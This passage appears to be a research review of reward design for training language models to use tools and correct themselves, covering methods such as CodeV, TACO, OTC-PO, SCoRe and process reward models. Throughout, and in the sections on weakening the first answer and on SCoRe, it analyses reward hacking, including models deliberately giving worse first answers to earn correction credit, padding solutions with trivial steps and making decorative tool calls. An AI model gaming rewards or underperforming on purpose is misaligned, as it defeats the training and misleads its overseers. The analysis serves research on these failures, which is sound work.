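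Some questions, such as certain counting problems, don't require searching the image. For these, Hou and colleagues keep the tool reward near zero and give a negative score only for obvious misuse, such as invalid coordinates, repeated crops that change nothing or avoidable code errors. Otherwise the model could earn extra reward by cropping on every question. The rule requires the developer to know which kinds of question need a search. Also, a relevant but unnecessary crop still earns full marks on a visual-search question that is easy for the model.

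### What the crop reward changed

The table shows average accuracy with different kinds of training. The last three rows all start from the model trained on example solutions.

| Training | Reasoning tests | Perception tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 62.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without example solutions | 52.9 | 67.0 |
| Example solutions only | 47.7 | 61.7 |
| Then right answers rewarded | 51.2 | 67.5 |
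| Then crops also judged by GPT-5-nano | 52.4 | 68.7 |
| Then crops also judged by Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54.2 | 69.7 |

The crop reward added 3.0 points on reasoning and 2.2 on perception. It also prevented the drift towards text-only reasoning that Hou and colleagues saw when they rewarded only right answers. The choice of judge changed the results by one to two points. They don't report how faithful the answer-only version was, so the example solutions could explain part of the higher faithfulness. The audit also uses nearly the same question as the training judge, so some improvement on it is unsurprising.

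A better test is whether the model needs the crops it makes. On V*, Hou and colleagues blacked out every returned image, replaced it with noise or an unrelated crop, or removed it. CodeV's reasoning changed in 79% to 90% of cases, while DeepEyes's changed in only 3% to 6%. But CodeV's final answer changed in only 8% to 10% of cases, compared with about 5% for DeepEyes and 1% to 4% for Pixel Reasoner. Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on tool outputs. This is convincing for its reasoning but much less so for its answers, since it usually reached the same answer without the original image.

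The judge adds substantial computation, which Hou and colleagues list as a limitation. If the batch size of 256 refers to questions, the 200 training steps produced about 410,000 rollouts, and the 32-billion-parameter judge had to process every crop in them.

### Comparing the answers before and after

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, replace the judge with two short tests of the model itself, which they call the Differential Answer-Probe Reward. The model reasons about the image and writes some code. Before the code runs, the software takes the reasoning so far, adds the tags that close the reasoning and open an answer, and records what the model writes. It does the same after the model has seen the tool's output and reasoned about it. A program scores each answer +1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if it can't read one. The value of the call is

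Δ = score after − score before

If the model first misreads a bus number as 389 and then reads it correctly as 339 after zooming in, Δ is 1 − (−1) = 2. If it first reads 339 and a blurry crop leads it to answer 389, Δ is −2. If both answers are right or both are wrong, Δ is 0. This reward measures the change in the answer's correctness, whereas Proof-of-Use altered the evidence and measured the model's assessment of it.

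The second answer benefits from the reasoning written after the call as well as from the image, so a model that makes a useless crop and then reasons more carefully can earn the full 2. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and describe Δ as the value of the whole "tool branch". They could have separated the two effects by replacing the crop with a blank image and letting the model reason again, though this would have required more generation. A lucky guess before the call also makes a useful crop look redundant.

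### Which words get the credit

Under ordinary GRPO, a right answer also makes a useless crop in the same rollout more likely. Feng and colleagues use Δ to decide which parts of the rollout receive the advantage for the final answer:

- Wrong to right: the whole rollout gets the credit.
- Right to right: only the reasoning before the call gets credit, because it had already solved the problem.
- Right to wrong: only the code and the text after it get the blame.
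- Wrong to wrong: only the reasoning before the call gets the blame, so that a failed attempt on a hard question doesn't discourage tool use.

They also normalise Δ within the group, multiply it by 0.15 and apply it to the entire rollout, except when Δ is negative. Suppose a group has one rollout of each kind, all in the correct format. The final-answer advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The normalised values of Δ are +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0, and the software ignores the negative one. The combined signals are:

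| Before → after | Reasoning before the call | Code and later text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | +1.21 | +1.21 |
| Right → right | +1 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong → wrong | −1 | 0 |

This follows the formula in the main text. In the pseudocode, the reasoning after the call always receives the final-answer advantage, and only the code loses it when Δ is 0. The difference affects most rollouts with a redundant call. The paper doesn't specify which version produced the results.

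### Results and what produced them

TACO's 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1% on twelve tests, compared with 56.5% for the untrained Qwen model. PyVision, the next-best agent of similar size, averaged 63.7%, and CodeV averaged 62.5%. On V*, TACO scored 89.6% and DeepEyes 85.6%, but the DeepEyes paper reports 90.1% for its own model, so small leads on this test depend on the testing setup. TACO's lead on 8K images was much larger, at 81.6% to PyVision's 74.3%. With a newer 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, TACO raised the average on five tests from 72.9% to 78.8%.

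It was also faster, taking 2.3 seconds per V* question compared with 3.4 for CodeV and 3.6 for PyVision, and its average response shrank from about 720 to 640 tokens during training. Feng and colleagues attribute this to fewer unnecessary calls, which is plausible, but they don't report the number of calls or the share that changed an answer.

Two ablations on five of the tests support parts of the design. The full method averaged 72.0%, compared with 70.0% without the routing rule and 67.5% when the reward was the sum of the two scores instead of their difference. However, the sum is a bad reward that encourages its own form of gaming, so the 4.5-point drop doesn't show how much rewarding the difference adds to ordinary training.

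The best evidence on that comes from varying the weight on Δ. Average accuracy across the twelve tests was 67.8% with a weight of 0.05, 68.1% with 0.15 and 67.7% with 0.5. Feng and colleagues don't report a weight of zero, but accuracy varied by less than half a point across a tenfold range of weights, so the direct reward for useful calls may explain little of the improvement. Δ could still matter through the routing rule. The training data may also matter, because Feng and colleagues removed example solutions to questions the untrained model always solved without tools and used Gemini 3 Pro to filter out poor ones.

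The reward needs two short answers per tool-using rollout and no second model, so it should take much less compute than CodeV's. Feng and colleagues don't report how much time the extra answers added to training, and they slightly exaggerate the contrast by describing CodeV's training judge as GPT-4o, which Hou and colleagues used only for the audit. The method needs questions with checkable answers, and when a rollout contains several calls, it assigns one value to all of them together.

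### When a call only confirms the answer

A call that confirms a right answer has a Δ of 0, which may discourage checking, but this matters less if accuracy is the only goal. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 questions before it zooms in, and zooming fixes six of the ten mistakes and spoils one right answer. Most of the calls get no reward, but the six corrections still lead training to favour zooming in.

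The problem is greater when the developer wants evidence as well as accuracy. A search that confirms what the model remembers gives the reader a source, but this kind of reward would give it no credit. CodeV's reward would give the equivalent crop full credit. Normalising within the group can also give a confirming call a negative advantage. If all eight rollouts end with the right answer but four were wrong before the call, the final-answer advantages are all zero. The four corrected rollouts then get +0.15, and the four that were right all along get −0.15, so training discourages the reasoning that solved the problem without help.

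### Weakening the first answer

That example gives the model an incentive to do badly before the call. It could do so without deliberately writing a wrong answer, by putting off the useful part of its reasoning, declaring the image too small to read, and making a poor guess when the software prompts it for an answer. In one of TACO's sample rollouts, the agent has to name the bank on a partly hidden banner. Before cropping the image, it writes that it can make out "BNP" and "...RIBAS" but needs a closer look. The crop may have been a sensible precaution, but a model that had learned to do badly before the call would write much the same thing.

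Feng and colleagues argue that the reward resists gaming, but they consider the opposite trick, in which the model writes its answer early. Both tests will then copy that answer and both scores will rise together, so the difference stays the same. They prove this in a line of algebra and support it with the run that rewarded the sum. In that run, the training reward rose fastest at first, then stalled and ended below ordinary GRPO's, while TACO's kept rising. This is reasonable evidence that subtracting the first score removes the incentive to write answers early.

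The proof assumes that both scores change by the same amount, but a weakened first answer lowers only one of them. Feng and colleagues report no test of this. They could have compared the accuracy of the model's first answers during training with its accuracy when it had to answer without tools. If first-answer accuracy fell while accuracy without tools stayed steady, the model was probably giving worse first answers than it could.

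They also point out that Δ has the form of a potential-based bonus, with the score of the model's current answer as the potential Φ. Let s₀ be the question, s₁ the state just before the call and s₂ the state after it. Potential-based shaping would add

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [0 − Φ(s₂)]

TACO rewards only the middle bracket, Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁). The first bracket, Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), would penalise the model for reasoning its way from a right answer to a wrong one before the call. Adding it would give Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on the answer just before the call. But as a reward for the whole rollout, this sum would no longer isolate the tool's contribution. Feng and colleagues say that their use of the theorem isn't an end-to-end guarantee.

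Models can game rewards for ordinary reasoning steps in a similar way. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "pump-and-dump" in which the model lowers its confidence in the right answer and then earns reward for restoring it. The paper's fix gives reward only when confidence exceeds its highest earlier level, including the level before any reasoning. If the confidence score starts at −1.0, falls to −2.0 and rises to −0.8, the model earns 0.2 instead of 1.2. Applied to TACO, this would stop a model from gaining reward by spoiling an answer it could have given immediately, but not by delaying its reasoning until after the call.

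### Comparing separate rollouts

Another option is to generate the answer without the tool as a complete rollout with its own reward. *CoBRA* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for searches. For each question, the software blocks the tool at the first decision in some rollouts and forces a search in the others. If three of four searching rollouts are right and one of four non-searching rollouts is, searching has a margin of 0.5 before the penalty for searching is subtracted. Training favours the searching rollouts if the final margin is positive and the non-searching ones if it is negative. It also compares each rollout with others of the same type, so a deliberately bad answer without a search loses reward. This gives the model less incentive to weaken its unaided answers than TACO does.

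A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way answered 57.3% of questions correctly with 1.24 searches per question, compared with 52.6% and 1.56 for a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model. In a separate ablation, removing the margin lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 48.2%. Comparing paired rollouts is still noisy, since two rollouts can differ for reasons unrelated to the tool. *CIPO* (2026) also compares paired rollouts, but limits how much the difference can change the reward and warns against treating the difference alone as a causal estimate.

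One of CoBRA's results is a reason to keep measuring unaided answers. Zou and colleagues report that on questions where searching had tended to hurt, accuracy fell from 67.7% before reinforcement learning to 58.2% after it, even though the model searched on fewer of them (16.4%, down from 24.9%). If those figures are right, its answers from memory probably got worse. Ordinary forgetting could explain that, but so could a reward that makes searching look better when unaided answers are weak.

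## Penalties for unnecessary tool calls

CoBRA subtracts a penalty for each search before crediting it. Many reward designs include a similar penalty because tool calls take time and often cost money. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, add that a model that looks everything up gets less practice at reasoning for itself.

Models can overuse tools even when tool calls earn no reward. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per question during training with an outcome reward alone. A procedure bonus can make this worse. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) rewards a model for covering the steps in a reference solution, and each extra call is another chance to match a step. To counter this, the method subtracts a penalty that grows once the model exceeds a budget based on the number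 of calls the task needs.

If the penalty for tool calls is too large, or applies to the wrong calls, the model can stop using a tool it needs.

### A reward that ended tool use

*S1-VL* (2026), from the developer ScienceOne AI, describes a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model for scientific images. The model can write code to crop, enlarge or draw on a picture. Its first reward for learning to use these tools was

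R = 0.5 × correct + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × efficiency

The efficiency score was 1 for zero or one call and fell with each call after that. The consistency score came from LLM judges. One checked whether the reasoning led to the answer. If the model had cropped the image, another checked whether the last crop contained enough information to answer the question, and the two judges' scores were averaged.

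The model stopped using tools altogether, and ScienceOne AI gives two reasons. A rollout with no calls received the full efficiency score, and it avoided the crop check, which was easy to fail early in training. A right answer with sound reasoning and no call earned the maximum reward of 1. Adding a poor crop reduced the reward to 0.85, and adding a perfect one left it at 1, so a call could increase the reward only by correcting a wrong answer.

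The revised reward is

R = 0.5 × correct + 0.3 × consistency + 0.1 × efficiency + 0.1 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the model makes at least one call. Efficiency is now 0 for no calls, 1 for one call, and ½(1 + cos((n − 1)π/7)) for n calls, up to a limit of eight. Output in the wrong format gets −1. The table compares the two rewards for right answers with sound reasoning.

| Rollout | First reward | Revised reward |
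|---|---|---|
| No call | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One call, useful crop | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One call, useless crop | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Both new terms favour making a call, so together they amount to a 0.2 bonus for the first call. A decorative crop now earns 0.05 more than answering directly. Further calls reduce the reward only slightly, so eight calls ending in a useful crop earn 0.90, which is still more than making no calls.

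A model could also game the crop check. A "crop" of the whole picture loses no information, so it should pass whenever the question is answerable. The check applies only when a call returns an image, so a line of code that prints a number may avoid it and earn the full 0.2.

It is also unclear whether wrong answers can earn the bonus. ScienceOne AI writes that a wrong answer reduces the reward to 0, but the printed formula would give a wrong answer up to 0.5. Even if wrong answers earn 0, a model that is right 80% of the time without a call averages a reward of 0.64. It would earn more by always making one well-aimed crop, even if its accuracy fell to 65%.

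ScienceOne AI criticises earlier rewards, including the one for DeepEyes, for encouraging tool use whether or not a question needs it, but its own bonus does the same. The evidence for its fix is a comparison of reward curves, which cannot show which tool calls were useful. This stage of training raised accuracy on a test with 4K images from 86.4% to 91.4%, so the model learned at least something useful.

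Earlier in the same project, the developers dealt with needless calls more directly. They deleted image operations that contributed nothing to an example solution but kept the written reasoning. Without this step, the model tuned on the examples scored 34.7% instead of 42.5% at classifying galaxies, and 51.4% instead of 58.4% on medical images.

### Searches triggered by a label

A model can also learn to call a tool for the wrong reason. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that could search the web or run Python. Half of its 1,000 training questions were factual questions, where search helps, and the rest were difficult maths problems from DeepMath.

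In each run they attached a cue to every question of one type and none of the other. The cue had no bearing on whether a question needed a tool. One cue was a tag that looked like a web-index reference, another was the label "[REFERENCE]", and a third was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. They then tested the model on each maths problem twice, once with the cue and once without it.

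The next table shows how often the model searched on these problems after training with the cue on factual questions. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems.

| Cue | DeepMath, without → with cue | GSM8K, without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| Answer-format instruction | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| Reference label | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

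The web-index tag raised needless searches on GSM8K by 39.2 points, and the format instruction raised them on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The instruction doesn't mention searching, but Yang and colleagues class it as a search cue because systems that retrieve documents before answering commonly use the same format. In models trained without a cue, adding one at test time changed the search rate by less than three points.

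The model was trained with only an outcome reward and no search bonus. During training, the cue appeared only on questions where searching tended to help, so the model had no incentive to ignore it. A bonus like R1-Searcher's would have rewarded these searches too.

The format instruction sometimes came with a loss of accuracy. The model solved 81.6% of GSM8K problems with the instruction and 93.4% without it. If the 9.5% search rate is the share of problems on which the model searched, the searches can explain at most 9.5 points of the 11.8-point drop.

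Yang and colleagues also attached cues suggesting code, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths questions, but these had no comparable effect. Python calls on factual questions rose by at most about five points, much as they did in models trained without the cue. Shortcuts formed only for search, seemingly because that was the tool the model had learned to use well. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%.

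Yang and colleagues swapped the cues to check whether their wording was responsible. Search cues on maths questions still produced no shortcut to Python, and code cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points. A strong shortcut therefore seemed to need both a tool the model had learned to use and a cue commonly associated with that tool. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but a comparison of only two tools is not enough to establish it as a rule.

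The strength of the association also mattered. When 80% of the training questions carrying the format instruction were factual, the instruction raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70%, it had no effect. Each figure comes from a single run of 30 training steps, so the threshold may well differ in other systems. Still, the result suggests using the same layout instructions across all types of task as an easy precaution.

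### Charging for calls that a judge finds unnecessary

Yang and colleagues' own repair was to charge the model for each needless call:

R = c − 0.5 × (number of calls judged unnecessary)

As before, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The judge, GPT-5 nano, receives the question, the type of tool and the model's input to the tool. A call is necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool. Calls for convenience or double-checking count as unnecessary.

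With this penalty, the model searched on at most 0.3% of the maths problems, with or without a cue. With the cues present, accuracy rose from 81.6–86.4% to about 92% on GSM8K and by about two to six points on DeepMath.

These tests can't show whether the model learned when to search, because maths problems of this kind never require searching. A model that had stopped searching entirely would do just as well. Yang and colleagues give no results for factual questions after training with the penalty, which would show whether the model searches too little. They also don't report how often the judge is wrong about whether a tool call was necessary.

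That error rate matters a great deal. Suppose the judge wrongly condemns one needed search in five. Each needed search then carries an expected charge of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If searching raises the model's accuracy from 60% to 65%, its expected reward falls:

| | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.60 |
| Search, with a perfect judge | 0.65 |
| Search, with one needed call in five condemned | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |

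Training will therefore tend to remove the search, even though searching improves the answers. For training to favor keeping it, the search would have to raise accuracy by more than 10 points. A question that takes three searches would need a gain of more than 30 points, because each search risks a penalty. If a single search raises accuracy by 5 points, it is worth making only if the judge wrongly labels fewer than one in ten needed calls unnecessary.

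The judge's instructions make such mistakes likely. They refer to "a competent model", but a small model may need to look up a fact that a larger one can produce without searching. They also rule out searching to confirm an answer, even if the developer added search so that readers could check the source. The formula also sets no limit on the total penalty, so a right answer with three calls judged unnecessary earns −0.5, less than a wrong answer with no calls.

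*ToolVision* (2026) measures the need for tools without a judge. Before reinforcement learning, it runs the model on each question with and without image tools and counts the right answers. Each question gets a weight of 0.5 for a strong need for tools, 0.2 for a weak need and 0 otherwise. During training, the model earns that weight as a bonus if it answers correctly, uses a tool and has no failed calls. Each call beyond six reduces the reward by 0.05. The weights reflect the model's own ability at the start of training, so some will go out of date as it learns to answer more questions directly, and will then reward calls it no longer needs.

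### Rewarding right answers reached with fewer calls

Wang and colleagues avoid deciding whether any particular call is necessary. Their method, OTC-PO, gives a right answer less reward the more calls it took:

R = c × t

In the version for PPO, the algorithm that uses a critic, t = cos(mπ / (2m + k)), where m is the number of calls and k is the maximum allowed. For search, k is 4, so a right answer earns 1 with no searches, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two, 0.59 with three and 0.5 with four. A wrong answer always earns 0.

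They multiply the two scores because adding them led to reward hacking. In trials with c + t, the model earned more by making fewer calls without getting the answer right. Suppose one search raises the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20%:

| | Answer directly | Search once |
|---|---|---|
| Added, c + t | 0.10 + 1 = 1.10 | 0.20 + 0.87 = 1.07 |
| Multiplied, c × t | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.20 × 0.87 = 0.17 |

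The added penalty discourages a search that doubles the model's accuracy. The multiplied penalty does not discourage that search, but a single search must still raise the chance of a right answer by more than about 15% of its starting value, such as from 10% to above 11.5%, or from 60% to above 69%. This penalty is therefore lighter on hard questions. On easier ones, it can remove searches that would have corrected some answers.

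The version for GRPO compares m, the number of calls made, with n, the fewest calls that have yet produced a right answer to the same question. A right answer with n calls earns the full reward of 1, and one with more calls earns less. The model is therefore not penalised for making two searches on a question that needs two. But a lucky guess can set n to 0, and training keeps the lowest value found, so every later search on that question carries a penalty.

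Wang and colleagues trained models with both versions and compared them with Search-R1, which rewards only correct answers. The table gives Search-R1's result first and OTC-PO's second.

| Model and algorithm | Natural Questions, accuracy | Searches | HotpotQA, accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, PPO | 40.3 → 35.5 | 1.74 → 1.01 | 27.9 → 26.0 | 1.72 → 1.03 |
| Qwen 3B, GRPO | 40.4 → 44.4 | 1.43 → 1.01 | 31.2 → 36.5 | 1.80 → 1.39 |
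| Qwen 7B, PPO | 44.9 → 44.6 | 3.28 → 1.04 | 38.0 → 38.3 | 3.74 → 1.46 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 39.9 → 44.4 | 1.70 → 0.99 | 34.1 → 36.6 | 2.11 → 1.01 |

The largest reduction in tool calls was 68.3%, for the 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on Natural Questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. The smaller model trained with PPO lost 4.8 points on the same questions. It also did worse on four of five other question sets and tied on the fifth. The smaller model probably had less stored knowledge to begin with, so losing its second search lowered its accuracy more.

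Wang and colleagues found GRPO less stable than PPO and say that their reward delayed its collapse. The delay could by itself improve the final model, which may explain the gains under GRPO. The team also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only when it lacked knowledge and to make every call count, so the reward may not account for the whole drop in tool calls.

The results for maths with Python were similar. The 7-billion-parameter model cut its calls from 2.1 to 0.7 per problem on AIME 2024 and still scored 36.7%. On AIME 2025 its score fell from 26.7% to 23.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

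Wang and colleagues also propose a measure called tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. It needs to be read alongside accuracy, because the small PPO model's tool productivity on Natural Questions rose by 51% while its accuracy fell by 4.8 points.

GRPO's normalisation can magnify an added penalty, just as it can a bonus. When every rollout in a group is wrong, even a tiny penalty can strongly discourage the model from searching on questions it can't yet answer. Multiplying the correctness reward by an efficiency factor prevents this because every wrong answer gets 0. *Act Wisely* (2026) argues that a strong efficiency penalty within a single reward makes models too cautious on difficult tasks. Its method calculates separate updates for accuracy and efficiency and combines them only at the end.

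Others make the penalty depend on the question. *LightSearcher* (2025) penalises extra searches only on questions that the model can answer from its own knowledge. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, forbid tools in at least two of every 16 rollouts, which gives direct evidence of whether the model needs them. They then multiply each reward by

d + (1 − d) × e^−(extra calls)

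Here d is the share of the 16 rollouts that are wrong, and extra calls are those beyond the fewest used in any correct rollout. If 14 of the 16 are correct, one extra call cuts the reward for a correct answer to 0.45. If two are correct, one extra call cuts it only to 0.92, so the model can keep experimenting with tools on hard questions.

For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method averaged 2.08 calls on four sets of multi-hop questions, compared with 2.87 under GRPO, and raised the average F1 score from 46.8% to 51.6%. The method also weights words according to the model's confidence, so the penalty may not have produced the whole improvement. In a separate test on HotpotQA, removing the penalty raised the number of calls from 1.99 to 3.49 and lowered F1 from 54.1% to 51.2%.

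The method achieved much less on easy questions. On GSM8K, the trained model still averaged 1.01 calls per problem, compared with 1.08 under GRPO, although the untrained model had solved 90.2% of these problems without tools. The tool-free rollouts use a prompt that forbids tools, so the model may learn to answer directly only when told to. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests contain mostly hard problems, and that measuring needless tool use properly would require a test set ranging from easy to hard.

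## Bonuses for self-correction and for each reasoning step

A program can count tool calls in a log, but the only evidence of careful reasoning is the text the model writes. Developers have tried to reward signs of care in that text, such as a corrected mistake, a step that a judge approves or a longer explanation, but a model can produce any of these without reasoning better.

### A bonus for correcting the first answer

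Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had models attempt each problem twice. After the first attempt, whether or not the answer was right, the model received the same message that there might be an error, with an instruction to correct it if so. Initially, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 maths problems fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, mostly because the model changed right answers to wrong ones.

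Ordinary rewards for right answers didn't teach the model to correct itself. It can do just as well on the training problems by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, and that is roughly what it learned. Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, therefore adds a bonus for improvement. Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second attempts are right and 0 if they are wrong. The first attempt earns r₁, and the second earns

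r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where α sets the size of the bonus. The two attempts together earn (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂, which gives these totals:

| First → second attempt | Total | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 1 + α | 1.5 | 2 | 11 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 1 − α | 0.5 | 0 | −9 |

A wrong answer followed by a right one scores higher than two right answers whenever α is greater than 1. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value above 1 and use 10. If training used these totals, a model that deliberately got every first answer wrong and corrected one in five would average 2.2, more than it would earn by answering correctly both times.

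### How SCoRe restrains the first attempt

SCoRe mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't train on the total. It credits the words in each attempt only with that attempt's own reward, so a first attempt gets 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong, and the bonus never reaches it. If training instead passed a fraction γ of the second reward back to the first attempt, that attempt would get

(1 − γα)r₁ + γ(1 + α)r₂

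and a wrong first answer would pay once γα was greater than 1. Kumar and colleagues tried γ = 0.8 with α = 1, which is below that threshold, and the model went back to not correcting itself. With α = 10, the weight on a right first answer would have been −7.

Keeping the rewards separate also means that, averaged over many rollouts, a bonus with α = 10 acts like an elevenfold weight on getting the second attempt right. Since r₁ is fixed by the time the model writes its second attempt, a right second attempt earns 11 more than a wrong one, whether the first answer was right (1 against −10) or wrong (11 against 0). Subtracting r₁ therefore makes no difference to the average update, although Kumar and colleagues describe the bonus as a reward for progress.

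The training also has a preliminary stage, which rewards only the second attempt and penalises the first for drifting from the original model's behaviour. For maths, this penalty has ten times the weight of the general drift penalty. This stage is mainly meant to get the model used to changing its answer, but it also keeps the model from learning to give worse first attempts. The second stage drops the extra penalty and rewards correct first answers instead. Neither measure guarantees that first attempts won't get worse, because the same weights produce both attempts and an update to one can affect the other.

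The table gives accuracy on the 500 maths problems.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 |
| Single attempts only | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| SCoRe without the preliminary stage | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |

First attempts were equally accurate with and without the bonus, so there is no sign that the model learned to get them wrong. The bonus raised second-attempt accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, or nine problems.

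SCoRe mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone. The share of problems on which it changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, though it also had fewer wrong answers to fix. On programming problems, where Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of problems on which it fixed a wrong answer rose more, from 7.9% to 15.2%, and first-attempt accuracy fell slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%.

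### Correction under argument

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, report seeing this exploit in their own codebase, where models made the first answer worse so that they would have something to correct. Their discussion of it gives no rate, so it is hard to know how serious the problem was.

In their method, the model answers a question, argues against its own answer in a separate context, rules on whether that argument's answer is right, and then gives a final answer. If the output is in the right format, the reward is

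R = β × (final answer right) + 0.4 × (ruling right) + (first answer right) − 0.5 × (bad switch or refusal)

The last term applies when the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one, or rejects a correct counterargument and ends with a wrong answer. β is 2 if the first answer and the counterargument's answer are both wrong, and 1 otherwise.

Unlike SCoRe, this method gives the whole exchange a single reward, so a model could in principle gain by giving a bad first answer and correcting it later. With a correct ruling, two right answers earn 2.4, and so does recovering from two wrong answers. Accepting a right counterargument after a wrong first answer earns 1.4. A deliberately wrong first answer can therefore at best match the reward for a right one. Abbasloo and Cheng found that first-answer accuracy rose during training, from an average of 53.3% to 55.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model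 Qwen3-8B.

They also trained SCoRe models for comparison and gave every model the same first answers, each with a counterargument written by Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table covers cases where exactly one side was right.

| Model | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a right counterargument |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 30.6% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, SCoRe | 26.9% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own counterarguments | 78.0% | 73.4% |
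| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 7.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B, SCoRe | 7.9% | 98.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B, trained on its own counterarguments | 63.1% | 75.2% |

SCoRe made almost no difference. The test is somewhat unfair to SCoRe, because its training includes a request to review the answer but never an opposing argument. Still, the restraint that Gemini learned with SCoRe may not hold when a user argues back.

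Models trained with the new method reject about a quarter of the counterarguments they should accept. The bonus for a correct ruling contributes to this. On another set of questions, Abbasloo and Cheng compared their Qwen model with one that had to give a ruling but got no bonus for a correct one. The bonus made the model keep right answers 6.2 percentage points more often and accept right counterarguments 7.6 points less often, so the average of the two rates hardly changed. They acknowledge that their checks for reward hacking would miss a model that had become stubborn, so the reward includes a penalty for stubbornness.

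### Scores for every step

Another way to reward careful reasoning is to score each step as the model writes it. A process reward model is a neural network that reads the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and returns a score for the current step. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey of reward models that some of these networks predict whether the step itself is correct, and others predict how likely it is to lead to a right answer. The training labels come from human experts or from automated methods.

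Step scores show the model where a solution went wrong. Liu and colleagues find that step scores often work better than whole-solution scores for choosing among finished solutions. The advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where noisy step scores can lead to severe reward hacking.

When the step scores are added up, every step with a positive score raises the total, so a model can increase its reward by writing more steps. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), models exploited this by padding their solutions with trivial steps. A line such as "so x is 5, as found above" earns a high score because it is correct, though it takes almost no work to write.

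The paper proposes two repairs. Let s_k be the score of step k. The clip repair subtracts a threshold η (eta) from each score and caps the result at zero:

clipped reward = min(s_k − η, 0)

A good step now earns nothing and a poor one loses something, so extra good steps can't raise the total.

The delta repair pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one, s_k − s_(k+1). The last scored step keeps its whole score, and the step that states the answer gets only the outcome reward, c. Training credits a step with all the reward from that point on. For the first of three scored steps, this is

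(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + s₃ + c = s₁ + c

The later scores cancel, much as they do in potential-based shaping, so each step gets credit only for its own score and the final answer, however many steps follow. In the general version, the step score also has a weight.

PURE, a method from 2025, replaces the sum with the minimum, so a solution is worth only as much as its worst step. The next table shows the credit that the first step of three invented solutions receives under each of the four rules, excluding the outcome reward.

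| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Clip, η = 0.7 | Delta | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 | 2.3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Sound, with two trivial steps added | 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.95, 0.95 | 4.2 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mistake, then three trivial steps | 0.9, 0.1, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 3.85 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Under the sum, the padded solution scores far higher than the original, and even the solution with a mistake scores higher than the sound one. The other rules give no extra credit for padding, but they differ in which steps lose credit for a mistake. Delta leaves the first step's credit at 0.9 and gives the mistaken step only 0.1, while clip and the minimum also lower the credit of the step before the mistake.

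None of these fixes is complete. Under delta, a trivial step still gets 0.95, compared with 0.6 for the difficult step the solution needs, so at any given point the reward somewhat favors writing the easy step first. Clip and the minimum can instead reward leaving out the difficult step. Without the step that scored 0.6, the sound solution's minimum rises to 0.8 and its clipped total rises to 0, unless the reward model penalizes the gap. The outcome reward needs enough weight to override the step scores and discourage both behaviors.

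Length rewards have the same weakness as summed step rewards, since the model controls the length. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo et al., 2025) found that a model given such a reward repeated itself instead of working further on the problem. Penalising repeated phrases catches verbatim copies, but a model can also fill space by rewording what it has already written.

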